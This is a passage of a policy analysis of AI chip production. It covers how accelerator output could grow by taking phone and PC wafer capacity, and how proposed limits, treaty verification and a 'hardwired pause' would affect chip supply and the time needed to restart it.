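A lack of chips could also weaken the software loop. If researchers can confirm their ideas only with large experiments, adding AI researchers will not help much. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to experiments and only 10% to final training runs. An attempt to measure how far research labor can replace experimental compute was inconclusive. Other research they cite found that algorithms improved about 2.5-fold a year at the largest scale but only 1.5-fold at small scale, which suggests that some software progress depends on more chips.

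AI companies are also using more chips to run AI models that do research. According to Cunningham and colleagues, OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run coding models internally had grown 100-fold in six months. If this continues, these models and their experiments will compete for the same chips, and extra accelerators will become more valuable to the software loop.

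Better AI also earns more revenue, which buys more chips, which help make better AI. Cunningham and colleagues model this economic loop by assuming that additions to computing power grow in proportion to economic output. For chips, this assumption is most plausible while AI companies can take wafers from other customers. Once AI has nearly all the wafers, extra spending will mostly raise prices or lengthen queues until new factories open. The loop could therefore weaken in the short run even as AI revenue kept growing.

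### Longer lead times

Epoch AI has argued that growth in compute is likely to slow because larger projects take longer. Investors are unlikely to commit trillions of dollars while the returns are so uncertain. They would rather expand in steps, perhaps tenfold at a time, and check the returns from each before paying for the next. Each step takes longer than the last because it needs larger data centers, power plants and eventually chip factories.

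| What limits the next step | One AI company's investment in compute | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Renting GPUs | Under $30 million | About zero |
| Buying GPUs | $30 million to $1 billion | Half a year |
| Building a data center | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
| Building a very large data center or power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 years |
| Re-equipping an existing chip factory | $30 billion | 2 years |
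| Building a new leading-edge factory | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

On these estimates, each tenfold increase adds about a year. If its compute kept growing 2.2-fold a year, OpenAI would have a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030. Longer lead times would delay that until about 2035.

Moving wafers within an existing node is faster than either of the last two rows, so the reserve of phone and PC capacity postpones the longest delays. Epoch AI expects existing factories to stop being sufficient when one company invests about $300 billion. That point should come sooner if several companies expand at once, because they share the same factories. Patel's estimate that the whole industry is spending about $1 trillion in 2026 suggests that point is close.

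Compute growth at the leading AI companies had not slowed much by 2026. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* cites testimony by OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, that the company would spend $50 billion on compute that year, triple its 2025 spending. OpenAI also forecast that its data center capacity would grow from 1.9 gigawatts in 2025 to a "low double-digit" number in 2027. If that means 12 gigawatts, capacity would grow 2.5-fold a year, down from threefold a year between 2023 and 2025. But these companies' compute can grow faster than world chip production if they use a larger share of it, so their growth is weak evidence against an industry-wide slowdown.

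Epoch AI acknowledges that better ways to predict AI's economic value could let investors commit sooner, and that enough political will could shorten construction. For example, xAI built its Colossus data center in 122 days, when one to two years is more typical. During a takeoff, investors who saw AI's value rising every month would have less reason to wait, but they would still need years to build a chip factory. Lead times are therefore a stronger reason to doubt that hardware would increase rapidly during a takeoff than to doubt that spending would.

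### What if AI uses the reserve first?

AI companies are already taking wafers from other uses to meet ordinary commercial demand. Davidson thinks "wake up" will very likely come before AI can automate 20% of cognitive tasks, which is where his measure of takeoff begins. In that case, companies would have used much of the reserve of phone and PC chip capacity before the takeoff started. If the reserve runs out around 2028 or 2029, hardware growth in a later takeoff would have to come from factories already under construction and from better chips.

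Using the reserve early still gives AI more chips when takeoff begins. Suppose the installed stock of AI chips is 1.5 units, and a third of the wafers go to AI, producing 1 unit a year. Raising AI's share to 90% increases output to 2.7 units a year. The next table compares making that change two years before takeoff with making it when takeoff begins. It again assumes that total wafer output and chip designs stay constant and that there is no manufacturing delay.

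| | Reallocation two years before takeoff | Reallocation when takeoff begins |
|---|---|---|
| Stock when takeoff begins | 6.9 | 3.5 |
| Growth in the first year of takeoff | 39% | 77% |
| Stock after two years of takeoff | 12.3 | 8.9 |

Moving chip capacity to AI early gives AI more computing power throughout the takeoff, but that computing power grows more slowly. The extra computing power could also make the takeoff start sooner by speeding up the research that leads to it. Society would then have less time to prepare, but the takeoff itself might be slower.

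AI may not take all the leading-edge capacity used for phones and PCs before a takeoff, since TSMC wants to keep Apple and other steady customers. The Decoder reports that in March 2026 SemiAnalysis expected TSMC to be unable to meet demand for at least two years, so AI companies will probably still want more wafers in early 2028. If phones, PCs and other products then had 40% of leading-edge wafers, TSMC or a government might respond to a takeoff by giving AI most of that share. AI chip output could rise by at most two thirds, or by half if other users kept 10% of all leading-edge wafers.

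## What does it imply for limits on accelerator production?

Governments could slow the growth of AI compute by limiting new chip factories, the wafers that AI uses, or accelerators. If factory output were frozen in 2026, AI's wafer supply could still grow about 2.7-fold, because AI could take over capacity from phones and PCs. A limit on accelerators would hold down their output, but if the limit failed, the freed production lines could switch back within about half a year.

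Interest in such limits grew in July 2026, when more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support international work on tools to "pace" automated AI development. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) takes pacing to mean controlling when developers create AI above a given capability level. President Trump rejected a slowdown in September, according to *The case for an AI speed limit collapsed in a weekend* (Hsiao, 2026). Anthropic executive Dario Amodei, who had proposed one, conceded that a verifiable limit between the United States and China might not be achievable.

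### Three places to set a limit

AI compute is the total number of wafers multiplied by AI's share of them and by the computing power per wafer. A limit on factories or EUV tools caps only the total number of wafers. A limit on AI wafers caps the product of the first two factors, and a limit on computing power caps the product of all three.

If a freeze stops total output from growing, AI can still gain wafers from other users until it reaches its maximum share. The next table is an illustrative calculation, not a forecast from any proposal. It assumes that AI wafers grow 2.2-fold a year up to a maximum share of 90%, and that total output would grow 20% a year without the freeze.

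| AI share when the freeze starts | AI wafers after two years, no freeze | AI wafers after two years, with freeze | When the freeze starts to slow AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 4.8× | 4.8× | After 2.8 years |
| One third | 3.9× | 2.7× | After 1.3 years |
| 60% | 2.2× | 1.5× | After 6 months |
| 90% | 1.4× | 1.0× | At once |

If AI's share of wafers were 10% when the freeze began, it would hurt only phone and PC makers for nearly three years. AI's share of N3 and N5 wafers was about a third in 2026, so a freeze then would have slowed the growth of AI compute after about 15 months.

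A ban on starting new factories would take longer to work. TSMC already has nearly 20 under construction, and a factory started in late 2026 would not produce wafers until about 2029. AI could use up the available phone and PC capacity around then, so the ban would begin to matter at about the time AI came to depend on new factories.

A halt to ASML's production would also act slowly, because it would stop the number of tools from growing but leave the existing ones running. *AI breakout time*, a post on LessWrong, argues that such a halt, or strict oversight of ASML, could immediately lock down the whole supply chain. But chipmakers already had 250 to 300 tools in March 2026. At Patel's 3.5 tools per gigawatt, those could support 70 to 85 gigawatts of AI chips a year if AI used them all, roughly four times what American data centers are adding in 2026.

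A limit on AI wafers directly blocks reallocation, but AI compute can still grow as chips improve. If compute per wafer grows 20% a year, the compute made from a fixed number of wafers doubles in just under four years. The limit would have to cover every leading-edge node, because if only N3 were limited, designers could use more N5 or N2. It would also have to cover older products such as Nvidia's H200, which uses the same limited manufacturing capacity as more advanced AI chips, according to the American think tank CNAS (2026).

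Limiting the number of accelerators is less effective, because designers can put more silicon into each one, as Nvidia did with the B200. A limit on total computing power avoids this problem, but it lets AI companies reach the limit with fewer wafers as chips improve. If computing power per wafer grows by 20% a year, they need 17% fewer wafers each year, and after four years they need about half as many. Phone makers could use the other half. If the limit then failed, AI companies could roughly double their output by taking back the wafers they had given up.

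### How soon could full output return?

Suppose a limit has halved accelerator output, and TSMC uses the freed N3 lines for phone chips. If the limit then fails, TSMC can switch the lines back at once, because the accelerators' designs and masks still exist. Output returns to its full rate after the usual 23 weeks of manufacturing and packaging.

That schedule depends on memory and packaging. The table compares four cases, all inferred from manufacturing times. A full year under the limit would yield 50% of normal output.

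| What is available when the limit fails | First extra accelerators | Full output | Output in the first year, compared with a normal year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stocks of logic dies and HBM, idle packaging lines | 10 weeks | 10 weeks | 90% |
| Enough HBM, idle packaging lines | 23 weeks | 23 weeks | 78% |
| No spare HBM for 26 weeks, idle packaging lines | 36 weeks | 36 weeks | 65% |
| Enough HBM, but half the packaging lines gone | 23 weeks | About 21 months | 60% |

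HBM would probably be the first obstacle. Memory makers would make ordinary DRAM on half their HBM lines rather than leave them idle. Switching back and delivering extra HBM is assumed to take 26 weeks, but a stockpile could cover the gap. New logic dies would be ready after 13 weeks, so the stockpile would have to supply half of normal HBM use for the remaining 13. Taking 2026 use as normal, that is about 4.4 billion gigabits, enough for 1.9 million Rubin GPUs.

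Packaging would delay the restart only if TSMC had removed the lines rather than kept them idle. Rebuilding half of the 2026 CoWoS packaging capacity would take about a year and a half at the pace of TSMC's 2025 expansion.

In the fastest case in the table, the limit counts only finished accelerators, so companies can comply while storing logic dies and HBM, then assemble them as soon as the limit fails. An effective limit would have to cover those parts as well.

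### What the proposals would do to chip production

Plans to halt AI mostly restrict access to large numbers of advanced chips or monitor how they are used, according to *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025). The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants to postpone AI far more capable than humans, has drafted a treaty with detailed terms on chip production. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition, led by the United States and China, that would prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ operations, about a quarter of what the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 required.

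The draft would let companies keep making AI chips. Inspectors would follow each chip from the manufacture of its logic and memory, through packaging, to a declared data center. Factories where they could not do this would have to stop making AI chips. The coalition's executive council could also limit annual production, leaving enough to replace old chips and expand modestly. The purpose would be to prevent a "breakout", in which a country leaves the agreement and tries to develop superintelligence before others can stop it. If monitoring proved infeasible, Scher and colleagues suggest banning all new AI chips.

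Scher and colleagues classify phone processors as "advanced computer chips", a category that includes AI chips and covers everything made at 28 nm or finer. Members could trade non-AI chips freely with each other but would need authorization to sell them to non-members. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that no clear line separates AI chips from non-AI chips, so their draft bases its data center rule on computing power. Inspectors would monitor any cluster more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s.

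The production limit is meant to stop countries from accumulating excess capacity, but it applies only to the output of AI chips. Judging from the draft's wording, a member could obey the limit while expanding factories for phone chips, then switch those lines to accelerators after leaving the agreement. The draft restricts transfers of equipment for making AI chips but lets members freely trade equipment for making other advanced chips, and the same EUV tool can make both. Scher and colleagues leave many definitions to a future annex, which could close the gap by classifying equipment by what it can make.

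Work on verification follows a similar approach. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) proposes halting production at any factory that inspectors cannot track and, in the worst case, halting all production of new chips. The goal is to control every chip that could contribute to a violation, including consumer chips if they became useful enough for prohibited training. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes how inspectors could use cameras, interviews and inventory audits to check a factory's capacity and look for unauthorized production. Those audits could also uncover hidden stocks of dies and HBM.

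In October 2026, more than two dozen researchers proposed a "hardwired pause" of perhaps ten years, during which factories would stop making chips that can train frontier models. Factories could still make "inference-only" chips, which run existing models but are impractical for training new ones. Some of these chips might have an approved model's design and parameters built into their circuits. Members of the group explain in Mint's *Pressing pause on the race to develop frontier AI isn't impossible* that governments would also phase out existing training chips and control sales of advanced lithography machines and rare earths.

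AI could therefore keep or even increase its share of wafers during a hardwired pause. The lines making inference-only chips would then be the easiest to switch back to training chips. By the same reasoning as in the restart example, the switch would take about half a year if the old designs, memory and packaging were still available.

Even a short return to production could yield a large cluster. William Fithian, a Berkeley statistician and co-author of the proposal, estimates in Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse* that OpenAI probably used more than 100,000 chips for four to six months to train GPT-6 Astra, its leading model. At 6.4 Rubin GPUs per N3 wafer, less than two weeks of phone makers' 2026 wafer allotment would be enough for 100,000 GPUs. A country that broke the pause early would use the training chips it already had, so new production would matter most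 after governments had phased out those chips.

AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario published in July 2026, recommends a plan in which the US and China delay superintelligence until 2040. Under this "Plan A", governments would intervene in consumer chip production only if it seemed on track to roughly double from its current level, according to Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*. They could then issue tradable production permits, require designs that can't be used for AI training, or both.

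*We need a hardware moratorium now*, another LessWrong post, calls for a complete halt to the production and sale of new AI accelerators. It argues that chip factories, unlike data centers, are hard to hide. A halt would be simpler to enforce than a production quota, but inspectors would still have to distinguish accelerators from other chips made in the same factories.

### Telling an accelerator wafer from a phone wafer

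Scher and colleagues think that inspectors could easily tell current AI chips from phone chips, because AI chips have large amounts of HBM and specialized circuits for multiplying matrices, the main calculation in AI models. But the HBM is added only during packaging, and inspectors who waited until then would have at most 10 weeks before the accelerators shipped. Checking wafers from the start, as the draft intends, would give them 23 weeks.

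Die size offers an earlier clue to which kind of chip a factory is making, though this is an inference from how factories work, and the draft does not include it as a test. A wafer holds about ten times as many phone processors as large accelerator dies, so the two are easy to tell apart by eye. Inspectors could also examine the masks.

Neither check would be conclusive by itself. Some server processors and networking chips are as large as accelerator dies, and a designer could divide an accelerator into several small dies. Many phone processors also contain AI circuits called neural processing units, which the draft's definition of AI chips includes only if the chip is "designed primarily" for AI. Inspectors would probably have to consider die size, circuit design and packaging together.

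Controlling memory and packaging might be easier. *Measured from the feed* (2026) notes that AI already takes up nearly all of both. A limit on HBM would therefore restrict most accelerators without requiring inspectors to sort millions of logic wafers. Scher and colleagues list HBM production among the first things to monitor. The limit would miss accelerators that use other memory, such as Nvidia's Rubin CPX as originally planned.

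Foundries could also check who their customers are. The United States introduced a Foundry Due Diligence Rule for this purpose in early 2025, but the Trump administration has said it won't enforce the rule, according to Tom's Hardware's *New US export controls reportedly target Chinese access to remote AI servers*. An international limit would need rules that rival governments accept. Friedman objects in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that Plan A's verification would still require countries to trust each other's declarations, the inspectors and the rules for classifying chips.

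### Could consumer chips replace accelerators?

A limit that moved wafers from accelerators to phones would also increase the supply of consumer chips. If those chips could train advanced AI, they would offset part of the limit's effect.

The phones' chip design and slow connections would be bigger obstacles than the number of chips. The wafers needed for 100,000 two-die accelerators could make about three million phone processors, and Patel expects companies to sell 800 million phones in 2026. But only part of a phone processor is designed for AI calculations, and phones have no fast connections to each other. In Scher and colleagues' draft, machines in different places count as one cluster if the links between them carry more than 25 gigabits a second. A 25-gigabit link is about 300 times slower than the terabyte a second that Patel gives for accelerators in the same rack.

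Someone could also connect many small clusters, each just below the monitoring threshold. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s would take two years to reach the prohibited 10²⁴ operations, so a faster run would need many such clusters. Their threshold also limits each cluster's memory to 1,280 gigabytes. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* argues that a secret network would need tens of thousands of nodes and technicians to visit them. This would give whistleblowers and investigators many chances to discover it.

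For consumer hardware, Astral Codex Ten argues that even the Chinese government could not secretly assemble 5% to 10% of all the world's computers for a project. The risk of a secret project would grow if consumer production rose enough that one country could obtain the same computing power without attracting attention. Plan A therefore calls for intervention as production approaches twice its current level.

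Limiting accelerators would move production toward phone and PC chips. AI's broad share of N3 is about 1.1 million wafers in 2026. If half of those wafers went to phone processors, they would yield about 320 million processors, equal to 40% of the number of phones Patel expects companies to sell. That is less than a doubling, but a government that limited accelerators would have to watch consumer chips more closely.

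### Factories outside the agreement

Countries that did not join an agreement to limit production could keep making accelerators. MIRI's governance team argues that the agreement could still work if its members controlled advanced chips, factories and access to cloud computing. The supply chain currently makes such control possible. *How to Catch a GPU* concludes that a factory for frontier AI chips would be too large and complex to build in secret today.

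China is the most important case. Fithian told Nautilus that China has probably come closest to building an independent supply chain, but that it still needs foreign components and has less AI hardware in the whole country than OpenAI has. *Building the pause button*, by the campaign group PauseAI, which wants a halt, reports that the Chinese foundry SMIC can make 7 nm AI chips with older lithography machines but gets low yields. A country outside the agreement could switch its own phone-chip production lines to AI chips, but with older processes and low yields it would get fewer and weaker accelerators per wafer than TSMC's customers do.

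These disadvantages do not make an agreement without China attractive. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in around six months. If the two countries made a deal but did not enforce it elsewhere, someone else might catch up in a couple of years. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argues that China will not accept a deal that leaves it permanently in second place, and that the United States should be ready to threaten trade restrictions to get a mutual one.

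An agreement could weaken over time even if every important country joined. *The Closing Window* (2026) warns that tracking new chips would become much harder if production spread to more factories or a new method made giant factories unnecessary. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models a pause in which computing power keeps growing. A country that cheated would then need steadily less time to reach the frontier where the others had stopped, so the others would have less time to respond. In one of Gan's examples, cooperation remains workable for about 19 months.

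A limit that only halved accelerator output would slow growth in the installed stock of accelerators without stopping it. If that stock equaled 1.5 years of normal output and no chips were retired, it would still grow by a third in the first year, compared with two thirds without the limit.

### Who would bear the cost?

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their agreement would be costly for industry and financial markets. But Krueger (2026), who supports the hardwired pause, argues in *The midterms weren't really about data centers* that the pause would not wreck the American economy. Companies could keep selling AI services and the chips that run them, so the pause would probably cost chipmakers less than a cut in all accelerators.

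TSMC's direct loss from halving accelerator production could be fairly small. AI uses about 1.4 million N3 and N5 wafers in 2026, including those for host processors and networking chips. Half of those are worth about $14 billion at Epoch AI's prices, or 8% of TSMC's expected revenue for the year. TSMC would also lose packaging revenue, and the most profitable part of its business would stop growing. The companies that design accelerators and build data centers would lose far more. At Patel's $50 billion per gigawatt, halving the 20 gigawatts that American data centers are adding would remove up to $500 billion of annual investment, though higher chip prices would offset some of that.

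Phone demand could reduce the chipmakers' losses. Apple, for example, might have bought some of the freed wafers during its 2026 shortage. But half of AI's N3 supply is about 550,000 wafers a year, more than the 437,000 that phone makers were due to use in 2026. Phone makers would have to more than double their N3 orders to absorb it all, so TSMC might have to cut prices or leave some lines idle.

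The limit would also free memory manufacturing capacity. Memory makers could use the capacity behind half of 2026's HBM output to make 52 to 70 billion gigabits of ordinary DRAM, or 13% to 18% of all DRAM demand. Phones would become cheaper to make, and sales should recover somewhat. The benefit to TSMC's leading-edge lines would be smaller, because few cheap phones use N3 processors. Memory makers might lose little revenue at first, since server DRAM earned more per wafer than HBM in early 2026, but the extra supply would push prices down.

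Strong phone demand would make a limit on accelerator production cheaper but also easier to reverse, because it would keep N3 lines running and ready to switch back to accelerators. A government that wanted a slower restart could pay TSMC to dismantle surplus CoWoS packaging lines, which phone chips hardly use.
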